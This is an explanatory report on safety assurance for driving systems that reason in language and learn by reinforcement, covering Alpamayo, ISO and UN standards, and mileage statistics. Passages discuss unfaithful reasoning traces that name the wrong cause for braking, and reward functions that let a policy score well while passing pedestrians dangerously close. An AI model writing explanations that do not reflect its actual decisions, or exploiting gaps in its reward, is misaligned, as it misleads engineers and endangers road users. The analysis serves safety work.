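# Safety and reliability of end-to-end driving systems that reason in language and are trained with reinforcement learning

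## Driving systems that reason in language and learn by reinforcement

An end-to-end driving system steers a car with one learned model, which turns camera video into a planned path for the next few seconds. Since 2023 researchers and carmakers have built such systems on top of language models. Some of these also write a short reason for the next manoeuvre, before or alongside the path. Developers train them first on recordings of human driving and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each. The best-documented family is Alpamayo, which the chip company NVIDIA (2026) describes as an open set of models, simulators and driving data for building driverless vehicles such as robotaxis.

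Older self-driving software was made of separate parts that engineers could test one by one. Newer systems mostly lack such parts, so engineers need different evidence to show that they are safe.

### One scene, three designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h towards a delivery van parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian steps out from behind the van.

A modular system handles this in stages. The perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, here a stationary van and a pedestrian 15 metres ahead at the edge of the lane. The prediction module forecasts that the pedestrian will be in the lane within a second. The planning module then computes a braking path, partly using hand-written rules. After a near miss, an engineer can check the log at each handover to see whether perception detected the pedestrian, and how early. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*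 (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that hand-written interfaces and rules fit unusual scenes badly, and that errors pass from one module to the next. If perception merges the half-visible pedestrian with the van, the prediction module makes no forecast for the pedestrian and the planner keeps the car at the same speed.

*Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, from Construction Physics, defines a policy as whatever maps a set of inputs to a set of actions. An end-to-end driving policy uses one network, so there are no handovers between modules. The network takes in the same video and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of timed positions for the car. Alpamayo's trajectory has 64 positions, one every tenth of a second, so it reaches 6.4 seconds ahead. In a braking trajectory, the positions bunch together short of the pedestrian. No part of the network has to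 correspond to an entry marked "pedestrian". The network learned to brake from recordings in which human drivers slowed for people near vans, because training adjusted it until its positions lay close to theirs. Some end-to-end networks also output detected objects and lane maps, which give the training extra guidance, so the division from modular design is less clean than the names suggest.

The third design starts from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text. Its developers have already trained it on very large collections of both, so it can answer questions about a road sign or a fire engine before it has processed any driving data. A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds a part that outputs movements. Hu and colleagues write the whole thing as

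a = H(F(x | θ))

where x is the input (camera images, the car's recent motion, perhaps a navigation instruction), F is the VLM with its learned parameters θ, and H is the "action head" that converts F's internal output into an action a. For the van scene, a reasoning VLA might first generate "slow down, because a pedestrian is entering the lane from behind the van" and then the braking trajectory. The sentence is the reasoning trace. NVIDIA calls its own format Chain-of-Causation, since each trace is meant to tie a driving decision to something visible in the scene.

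The head H can write coordinates as text, compute them directly as numbers, pick the best of many candidate paths, or refine random noise step by step into a path, which is the diffusion method that Alpamayo uses. The words and the path can therefore come from different parts of the model.

Many developers keep the VLM out of the fast loop altogether. Hu and colleagues call this the dual-system design, in which a slow VLM supplies guidance and a faster planner produces the trajectory. Developers do this because generating text token by token takes a long and unpredictable time and because VLMs judge exact positions poorly, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In an example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear,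 but the VLM's signal prompts a different route.

Driving systems can also reason without text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 130 driving methods by the intermediate step between observation and action. In some, that step uses predicted future images, compressed internal states or retrieved past experiences instead of text.

### Learning from recordings, learning from practice

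Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. It requires many hours of recordings (NVIDIA used 80,000 for the first Alpamayo models) but no definition of good driving. If the policy's path runs 20 centimetres too close to the van, the car is in a position that human drivers seldom occupied, so the policy's next output is a little less reliable, and the one after that less reliable still. The recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a mistake because competent drivers rarely made it. This problem is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

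A subtler failure is causal confusion. A car that was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now, so a network can match the recordings fairly well by continuing the car's recent motion and largely ignoring the pedestrian it is braking for. Researchers call this the copycat problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which releases an open driving model with its full training recipe, names it as one of the two main difficulties in training driving policies. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first Alpamayo model, raises a more basic objection to imitative training in general, which is that copying what an expert did is only a stand-in for pursuing the expert's goal.

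Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy with a score instead of the recording. The policy makes several attempts at the same situation, called rollouts. A reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Alpamayo-R1* used RL to improve the quality of the reasoning text (as rated by a larger reasoning model), the agreement between text and trajectory, and the trajectory itself. A developer can compute scores like these without letting the trajectory change the scene. In closed-loop RL, the policy drives in a simulator, and a path that runs too close to the van ends in a simulated collision and a low reward. Only closed-loop training lets the policy learn from the consequences of its own mistakes, which imitation does not provide. Waymo trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, and NVIDIA offers a closed-loop framework called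 AlpaGym. Hu and colleagues list problems with closed-loop training, including the large number of attempts it needs, the difficulty of designing the reward, and the gap between simulator and road.

The same distinction applies to testing. An open-loop test feeds the policy a recording and measures how far its planned trajectory is from the human driver's. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but never responds. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, in simulation or on a road, so each action changes the next camera image. A policy can stay close to the human path in every recorded frame and still drift into another vehicle when it controls the car.

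### Why developers added language

A recording fleet passes thousands of parked vans for each burning car or police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call the large set of individually rare situations the long tail. *Alpamayo-R1* argues for reasoning on the grounds that imitation-trained policies stay brittle in rare, dangerous scenes, because they have few examples to train on and learn little about cause and effect. A VLM adds knowledge from outside the driving logs, and developers can inspect and reward the reasons it writes.

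The paper reports planning accuracy up to 12% better on challenging cases than a baseline that outputs only a trajectory. This is evidence that reasoning helped within one family of models, but weaker evidence that good driving needs language. In November 2026, KE:SAI reported that a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have about 10 billion parameters each, in NVIDIA's own simulator, AlpaSim. The KE:SAI policy is far too small to contain a language model of the same kind, and it was trained in under a day on one eight-GPU machine. However, the models differ in size, data and training recipe, and KE:SAI's headline claim does not extend to the larger Alpamayo 2 Super. The result therefore does not settle whether reasoning helps in rare scenes, but it makes it hard to treat a reasoning trace as a sign of better driving in general.

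### From early networks to reasoning models

Hu and colleagues trace end-to-end driving back to ALVINN, a small network that steered a test vehicle from camera images in the late 1980s, and ChauffeurNet, Waymo's imitation-trained planner of 2018. *物理AI重塑智驾*, from the commentary outlet 巨潮WAVE (2026), dates the turning point for consumer cars to March 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in North America and replaced some 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network.

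Language entered driving research separately, through 2023 systems such as GPT-Driver that treated planning as text generation. That July, Google announced RT-2, a robot-control model. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the company coined the term "vision-language-action" for it. Driving versions soon followed, with LINGO-2 from the British company Wayve and the research model EMMA from Waymo. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes EMMA as a Gemini-based network that takes images, a route command and the car's past motion and outputs future waypoints.

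The models of 2025 and 2026 added reinforcement learning aimed partly at the reasoning. The method came from text models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose training rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied it to driving in *AutoDrive-R²*. They fine-tuned a VLA on written reasoning and then trained it by RL, much the same order as in *Alpamayo-R1*.

NVIDIA has since released several generations of Alpamayo, and descriptions of them quickly become outdated. In August 2026 the company still called every Alpamayo model a cloud-side "teacher", a large model whose outputs developers use to train a smaller "student" for the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published on 10 November, introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has a 2-billion-parameter backbone. NVIDIA designed it to run on the vehicle's own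 computer and to generate reasoning only when a scene requires it.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much this matters for safety depends on who is responsible for watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, and levels 2 to 4 are relevant here. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the human supervises constantly and must step in without being prompted. At level 3, the system does all the driving under stated conditions, and the human may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the system needs no human fallback because it brings the car to a safe state itself if something fails. The stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather) form the operational design domain, or ODD.

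If a level 2 policy misses a pedestrian behind a van, an attentive driver may still brake, but a level 4 system can't rely on a driver to do so. The industry disagrees about how to move from level 2 to level 4. ChinaEVHome's *Xpeng Unveils Second-Gen VLA, Claims Fivefold Edge in Race to L4 Autonomy* (2026) quotes Xpeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, arguing that the industry should skip level 3 because responsibility still lies with the driver. This is his interpretation, not SAE's definition. Waymo doubts that a driver-assistance system can be upgraded to full autonomy at all, and calls this approach "a false summit".

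### Who says they use such models

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has made some of the most explicit claims about cars already on sale. Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out 'end-to-end + VLM' smart driving system via OTA* (2024) reported that the company shipped an end-to-end network paired with a VLM in October 2024. In a stock-exchange filing, Li Auto lists its "VLA Driver large model" as standard on two 2025 models, the i8 and i6. An update in January 2026 added reinforcement learning, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches*. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) put the next version's reach at nearly one million users.

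XPENG (2026) announced in June that its VLA 2.0 had entered mass production, but the company says the system goes straight from vision to action, with the language step removed. A car with "VLA" on its specification sheet therefore may not produce a reason for its actions. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in February that Volkswagen will be the system's first outside customer. Another Chinese supplier, Momenta, builds its production system around reinforcement learning and a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will develop), according to S&P Global's *Auto China 2026* (2026).

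Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that some reasoning already shipped in version 14.2 of Full Self-Driving (Teslarati, *Tesla AI Head says future FSD feature has already partially shipped*). It is used for rerouting around construction and choosing a parking space, and Tesla still tells drivers to supervise, Internet Info Agency (2026) noted in January. Tesla has published no technical report on the design, so outsiders cannot tell whether this "reasoning" means generated text, or whether it affects emergency manoeuvres. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Tesla with Wayve and Waabi as companies that claim humanlike reasoning for end-to-end systems, but the claim alone doesn't establish that text steers any of their cars.

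Waymo, which operates driverless robotaxis, uses reinforcement learning and a VLM trained with Gemini, but it rejects the pure end-to-end design. A Waymo conference slide shows "rationales & text tokens" inside its foundation model but does not make clear what role they have in a car carrying passengers.

Alpamayo has been downloaded many times but had no confirmed production use as of August 2026. NVIDIA says Lucid, JLR and Uber are interested, and expects the first production vehicles with models distilled from Alpamayo around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The Swedish trucking company Einride plans to run Alpamayo first in shadow mode, computing decisions without controlling the vehicle, with a live road evaluation in the second half of 2027, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*.

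### The assurance problem

Engineers can argue that a modular driving system is safe by setting a requirement for each module and testing the module against it. For example, the perception module might have to detect a half-hidden pedestrian at a given distance within a set number of milliseconds. An end-to-end policy may have no intermediate output on which to run that test. If the car brakes late for the pedestrian, engineers can't tell from the trajectory alone whether the network failed to detect the person, misjudged their walking speed or copied late braking from its training recordings.

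Waymo responds by keeping some structure in its system. Its components exchange learned signals, but they also produce explicit objects and road layouts that other software can check. A separate onboard layer tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has run both the tools and the robotaxis, so its judgement should be taken seriously, but Axios points out that the standards it recommends also favour Waymo, which has the longest head start.

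Specifying behaviour is difficult even where the interfaces remain. Nobody writes down how an end-to-end policy should treat a parked van. Its behaviour depends on which drivers the developer recorded, which clips were kept and what the reward function measured. If the reward penalises collisions and slow progress but not passing 30 centimetres from a pedestrian, the policy can learn to pass that close and still score well. Retraining to fix behaviour in one scene can also change it in others, and reviewers have no changed line of code to inspect.

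NVIDIA says the reasoning trace makes decisions "inspectable and auditable", and suggests using it to find out whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action. This works only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the trajectory. Tang and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, warn of post-hoc rationalisation, where text can look like reasoning although a separate planner or action head produced the path. In the van scene, a car might brake because the vehicle ahead braked, while the trace attributes the braking to the pedestrian. The trace would describe the scene accurately and the braking would be correct, so an engineer reading the log would conclude that the car responds to pedestrians behind vans. The error would go unnoticed until there was no vehicle ahead.

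## Setting the safety target

Before developers train or test a driving policy, they need to write down where and when the car will drive itself, what could go wrong there, how much risk is acceptable, and what evidence would show that the risk is low enough. If they set the acceptable level of risk after seeing the test results, they can nearly always find one that the policy meets.

The "where and when" is the operational design domain. For the street with the parked van, it might be "roads with limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, dry or wet, without snow". Each condition adds requirements. Wet roads lengthen braking distances, and driving under street lighting means that the recordings and tests must include people in dark coats at night. The hazards are the ways the car could hurt someone within those conditions. The acceptance criterion might be "fewer deaths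 per mile than human drivers on the same streets". The evidence might be a mixture of simulated scenes, test-track runs and road miles, with the amount of each fixed in advance.

### What the standards cover

The main standard for electronic faults in cars is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the malfunctions, rate the resulting hazards and derive safety goals from them. This method suits the computer that runs a driving policy. A memory error can corrupt one of the network's parameters, or a camera can freeze on its last frame, and engineers have well-tested ways to detect both. The 2018 edition is still current, but a draft of the next one went out for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, according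 to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. The scope in that entry excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the system drives when nothing is broken.

That exclusion covers many of the ways a learned policy can fail. The network can run correctly on working hardware and still drive into the pedestrian because its training recordings contained few people stepping out from behind vans. ISO 26262 doesn't cover that crash, because nothing malfunctioned.

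ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", such as failing to perceive the surroundings, reacting badly to small changes in sensor input, or making unexpected decisions. ISO says these insufficiencies matter particularly for machine learning. Engineers search for triggering conditions (low sun behind a pedestrian, for example), test known hazardous scenarios, and then estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. They must also specify an acceptance criterion for that remaining risk. The 2022 edition is current, but ISO began studying a working draft of its successor on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope includes remote operators whose messages affect the vehicle's decisions.

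ISO 21448 can be applied to reinforcement learning because it counts a poor specification as a source of hazards, and a reward function is a kind of specification. A reward that omits passing distance is therefore an insufficiency in the standard's sense, even if the training code has no bugs. The standard's approach to testing is harder to apply because it uses a sense-plan-act model, with separate clauses for verifying sensing, the planning algorithm and actuation. If an end-to-end policy has no intermediate output, engineers can still follow the clause on testing the integrated system, but they can't run thousands of inexpensive perception tests and use the results in the safety argument for the whole car. A reasoning trace can replace the missing perception output only if it is faithful.

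In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full standard. It has clauses on datasets, safety requirements, testing, field monitoring and retraining, but leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. ISO writes that AI uses vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the product or process, so the document offers principles for building a separate safety argument for each project.

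The ISO document's guidance on deriving requirements for machine learning concerns supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and no heading names reinforcement learning. Engineers can search a fixed dataset for missing pedestrians, but with reinforcement learning they would have to examine the reward and the simulator just as closely. The document also excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, such as NVIDIA's cloud-side Alpamayo teacher models, although developers may use it as a reference for them. The student model in the car is within scope, but some of its errors may originate in the teacher. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and its catalogue lists two preliminary projects for a successor as abandoned.

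UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), instead requires developers to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for a particular use. This third and current edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A safety case can cover an end-to-end design without dividing it into modules, but the developer has to devise the argument. UL 4600 also assumes operation without human supervision, so it does not cover a level 2 car, even one sold with a "VLA" on its specification sheet.

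The newer ISO/TS 5083 is meant to combine these pieces for levels 3 and 4. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching specification that builds on the three ISO documents. The paper still concludes that developers of end-to-end systems can't easily rely on standards alone, because the field lacks validated standards for such new technology. One author works at Wayve, which would benefit from flexible rules, but the gaps in the standards' scope statements also support the conclusion.

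Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on a precise specification and a stable list of hazards, whereas developers discover many of an AI system's abilities and failures after training. Their examples come mostly from generative AI, but the point also applies to a driving policy built on a vision-language model. The team developing such a policy needs a hazard list before training and has to revise it afterwards.

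### A hazard analysis for yielding to a pedestrian

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazards of SimLingo, a research VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator. They listed five functions, including processing camera information and commenting on the driving scene, and nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They worked out what would happen if a function failed in each situation, then rated how severe, likely and controllable the harm would be. Their main concern was instructions from users. For example, the system should refuse if a passenger tells the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

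The same method works for a policy that takes no instructions, since it can still hit a pedestrian. Suppose the car is again travelling at 40 km/h when the pedestrian appears from behind the van 15 metres ahead. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so with hard braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs 7.7 metres to stop. That leaves 7.3 metres before braking must start, which the car covers in about 0.66 seconds. In that time the system has to capture the image, run the network and apply the brakes. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 12.3 metres to stop, and the system has only 0.24 seconds.

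At 30 km/h on the same wet road, the system would have 0.97 seconds to react. So before it trains anything, the team has to record whether it will require the policy to slow down beside parked vans in the wet or exclude such streets from the operational design domain when it rains. Faster computing would also help, but it can't save much time when the budget is only a quarter of a second.

The table lists four places where yielding can fail. The limits in the last column are illustrative, and a team would have to justify them for its own vehicle and streets.

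| Where it fails | What happens beside the van | A test that could expose it | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The network doesn't register the pedestrian until their whole body is visible | Vary clothing, light and how much of the body the van hides, and record when braking starts | On a dry road at 40 km/h, full braking starts within 0.6 seconds of the pedestrian coming into view |
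| Reasoning | The trace mentions the pedestrian but wrongly concludes that they will wait | Use pedestrians who walk on, hesitate or turn back | The policy yields whenever the pedestrian could reach the lane before the car has passed |
| Trajectory | The decision to yield is right, but the path stops the car half a metre too late | Let the policy drive in closed loop and measure the smallest gap | The car stops at least 1 metre short |
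| Link between reasoning and trajectory | The trace reads "yield" while the path keeps its speed, or the path brakes for some other reason | Remove the pedestrian from the scene and see whether the trace and the path both change | The path carries out the stated decision, and the stated cause affects the path |

Which safety standard applies to a symptom depends on its cause. If the car brakes late because a camera froze, ISO 26262 applies and the remedy may be a second camera. If it brakes late because the network handles partly hidden people poorly, ISO 21448 applies and a second camera of the same kind may not help. Engineers who record only "late braking" won't know which remedy to try.

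The link between reasoning and trajectory is the hardest row to classify. A trace that reads "yield" beside a trajectory that maintains speed is an immediate danger, while correct braking with a wrong explanation causes no immediate harm. Whether the wrong explanation belongs on the hazard list depends on how people use the traces. It does if engineers cite them as evidence that the policy responds to pedestrians. If the safety argument doesn't use the traces, the team can leave this failure off the list, but it can then no longer claim that written reasons make the car safer to approve. SimLingo's list of functions includes commentary that follows the driving scenario, which the commentary can do without naming what caused the braking.

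Regulators haven't settled the matter either. The British government decided that its draft safety principles for automated vehicles did not need a separate principle for explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). A developer who wants credit for a readable trace in Britain would have to show that it improves the driving or helps people check it.

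### How safe is safe enough

ISO's phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" is also the basis of UN Regulation No. 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that both use the idea consistently but leave open which types of harm count. The criterion usefully covers every hazard, including ones that no human driver causes, such as a network mistaking a poster for a person. However, it doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. Both regulations use human driving as the baseline, so the remaining dispute is over which human drivers to use.

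**Better than the average driver.** Engineers call one version of this target a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. The EU regulation gives a similar criterion, net accident statistics, as an example. If a system that meets the target replaces human driving, fewer people should die. But the average includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers, so a sober and attentive person could be less safe letting the system drive. The British safety charity RoSPA similarly objects that aggregate comparisons can hide differences in experience, impairment and driving conditions. The benchmark also depends on the human's vehicle, since a new car with automatic emergency braking is harder to beat than the average car on the road.

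In June 2026, the United Nations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which require an automated system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The quoted wording is from the January draft, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Bennett Jones describes the rules as the first global framework for levels 3 to 5 in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Britain's draft principles use nearly the same test and group the relevant behaviour under five themes, including anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British government says this bar is above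 the average human driver in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

The careful-driver criterion is useful for writing requirements because engineers can apply it to a single scene. For example, a careful driver slows beside a parked van before anyone appears, so the policy should too. The criterion is much less useful as a statistic because crash records don't separate careful drivers from careless ones, and nobody has counted the miles that careful drivers travel. A policy could also behave like a careful driver in every tested scene and still fail in a rare case that any careful driver would handle, such as reacting to a person in a carnival costume.

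The UN rules don't set a numerical safety target either. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the chair who presented the drafts said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers and approval authorities will have to define "competent and careful" in measurable terms.

A safety target could set a separate limit for each type of harm. None of these regulations clearly adopts this approach, but it follows from the complaints about aggregates. Suppose that, over the same distance on the same streets, human drivers kill six vehicle occupants and four pedestrians, while an automated fleet kills two occupants and six pedestrians. Total deaths fall from ten to eight, so the fleet achieves a positive risk balance. But deaths rise by 50% among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in it, so the fleet would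 fail a separate limit on pedestrian deaths set at the human level.

Someone who cares only about total deaths will object that this limit keeps a life-saving system off the road. That disagreement is about fairness, so more test data won't settle it. Showing that a system meets the limit also takes more driving, because each narrower category of harm is rarer than the total.

It seems sensible to combine the criteria, since they can't replace each other. The careful-driver standard can define correct behaviour in each scene, and crash statistics with separate limits can show whether that behaviour reduces injuries overall.

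### What a record without failures can show

Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes N trials in a row is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gives an upper bound, so the true failure rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't show that.

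For road deaths, each mile can be treated as a trial. At the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death before the upper bound on its death rate falls to the human rate. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, put the rate at 1.19 for 2024, and its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at 1.10. Its newest estimate, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* (2026), is 1.02 for January to June 2026, but the full-year rate will probably be higher because the first half of the year tends to have a lower rate than the second. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, estimates 1.12 for the same six months.

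| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| US, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| US, first half of 2026, NHTSA | 1.02 | 294 million |
| US, first half of 2026, NSC | 1.12 | 268 million |
| New Mexico, 2025 (estimate) | 1.59 | 189 million |
| Rhode Island, 2025 (estimate) | 0.47 | 638 million |

The choice of benchmark can therefore more than triple the requirement. Even a state average mixes motorways with city streets, and a robotaxi may use only city streets. The fleet and the benchmark also need to count the same thing. NHTSA's rate is based on deaths, so a crash that kills three people adds three. It isn't directly comparable with a rate based on fatal crashes, or on every fatal crash that involved one of the fleet's cars.

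Requiring zero deaths over 273 million miles would also reject many systems that are safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers in 2025 would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths and have a 22% chance of none, and even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. After a single death, the distance needed to reach the same bound rises to about 431 million miles. A better plan states in advance how many deaths it allows over how many miles.

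Injury crashes are more common than fatal ones, so a team can reach a useful bound on their rate much sooner. It then has to argue that fewer injuries imply fewer deaths, which may be false if the policy avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a person when driving fast. Setting a separate limit for each type of harm requires even more miles. If one death in six were a pedestrian's, the 2025 pedestrian death rate would be about 0.18 per 100 million miles, and showing that a system matches it would take over 1.6 billion miles without a pedestrian death.

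Simulated scenes are far cheaper than miles, but the same rule applies. If a policy passes all 75 scenes in a test suite, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/75, or one in 25 scenes of that kind. With 913 scenes and no failures, the bound falls to about one in 304. If a car met a scene of that difficulty every 1,000 miles, passing the larger suite would not rule out a failure every 304,000 miles. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million scenes would take three million scenes without a failure.

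These figures are valid only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the car will drive, which is seldom true of test scenes. Developers may cut several scenes from one drive, with the same weather and junction, and a policy that passes one will probably pass the rest. If the 913 scenes consisted of about 91 groups of ten near-copies, they would provide about as much information as 91 independent scenes, and the bound would be 3.3%. Running one scene ten times with different random seeds also adds little information, because it measures only how much the policy's output varies in that scene and doesn't test the policy on streets that the suite leaves out.

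Road miles have the same weakness. Every car in a fleet runs the same network, so if one car misreads a temporary road layout, the others that pass it probably will too. In a fleet with human drivers, mistakes are spread over many different people. Ten million miles in dry weather are also weak evidence of how the fleet will drive in the first week of snow.

The calculation also assumes a fixed software version. The UN rules partly support this assumption, since automated systems may not rely on learning that modifies them while they drive, as Bennett Jones explains. But developers still release updates, and a retrained policy is a different function from the one that drove the earlier miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need about five and a half years to collect 273 million miles, and a developer that retrains every two months would replace the policy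 more than 30 times before then. Strictly, the count restarts each time. To keep counting the old miles, the developer must show that the update made nothing worse in scenes where the old policy already hardly ever failed.

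## Building the policy and teaching it to reason

The developer's choices before training limit what anyone can later show about the policy. The most important choice is how to connect the reasoning to the trajectory.

### How the reasoning reaches the path

Alpamayo-R1 writes its reasoning before it plans a trajectory. Its language model produces the reasoning trace one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the trajectory decoder has access to the finished trace. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the decoder draws on everything the language model has stored at the matching layer, which also includes the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt. An inspector who reads "slow down, because a pedestrian is entering the lane" therefore knows that the decoder had access to this sentence, but the decoder could have planned the braking from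 the images alone.

In the dual-system design, a slow language model advises a fast planner. DriveVLM, which writes its plan in stages from perception to planning, has a standalone version and a dual version. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, Tang and colleagues list an average path error of 0.40 metres for the language model alone and 0.31 metres for the dual version. *CoT4AD* (Wang, Yu and Tang, 2025) gives collision rates of 0.27% and 0.10% for the same pair. These open-loop results are weak evidence about reasoning, because a simple baseline that plans from the car's own motion has an error of 0.35 metres in the same comparison.

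An inspector of a dual system can read the slow model's advice, but has to check separately whether the fast planner followed it. The advice also goes out of date. If the slow model needs one second, a car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres before the advice arrives, which is most of the distance to a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead. The slow model might have advised slowing down for the parked van, but the fast planner has to respond to the pedestrian without its help.

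*ORION* (2025) guides its planner with a vector instead of text. Its language model takes in the scene, the recent past and any user instructions, can answer questions about them, and generates the vector, called a "planning token". A separate planner uses this token to produce several possible trajectories. An inspector can read the model's description of the scene, but the description affects the path, if at all, only through numbers that have no agreed meaning. CoT4AD is trained on explicit steps of perception, question answering and prediction, but on the road it computes the path in a single pass and writes nothing for an inspector to read.

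Reasoning can also stay in the network's internal vectors, called hidden states. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes Latent-CoT-Drive, a model trained to alternate between proposing the car's motion and predicting the resulting scene. It proposes one second of driving as ten motion tokens, uses two more tokens to predict where surrounding road users will be relative to the car, and then proposes the next second. By default, it does this for two alternative five-second plans before it outputs the final trajectory. For example, the car might brake in one plan and keep its speed in the other.

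An engineer can draw both plans on a map, because they use the same vocabulary as the final path. The predictions are harder to inspect, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to convert them into a form people can interpret. The engineer could see that the model had generated a plan to drive on, but not where it predicted the pedestrian would be.

After reinforcement learning, Latent-CoT-Drive, which reasons in hidden states, had an average path error of 1.626 metres, against 1.650 for a model that reasons in text and 1.762 for one that doesn't reason. Text reasoning had lower error in 9 of the 15 scene types in the paper's table, including cut-ins (1.884 metres against 2.385) and scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, although the paper claims that Latent-CoT-Drive did better in every type. Across the 14 specific types, both models average about 1.78 metres, so Latent-CoT-Drive's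 overall lead comes from the "general driving" clips, which make up 30% of the set. The comparison was also uneven, because the text model had pretrained on over 100 times as much driving data and only Latent-CoT-Drive had the extra reinforcement learning.

XPENG's *XCoT-VLA* (2026) keeps the reasoning readable but shortens it to between two and six tokens from a fixed vocabulary of driving intentions. For a right turn near a pedestrian, the tokens stand for "prepare to turn right", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard". The fixed vocabulary makes logs easy to search, so an engineer can list every case where the policy chose "yield to hazard" but planned to keep the same speed, without interpreting free text. However, the token doesn't name the hazard, so it would be the same for a pedestrian, an opening door or a loose dog.

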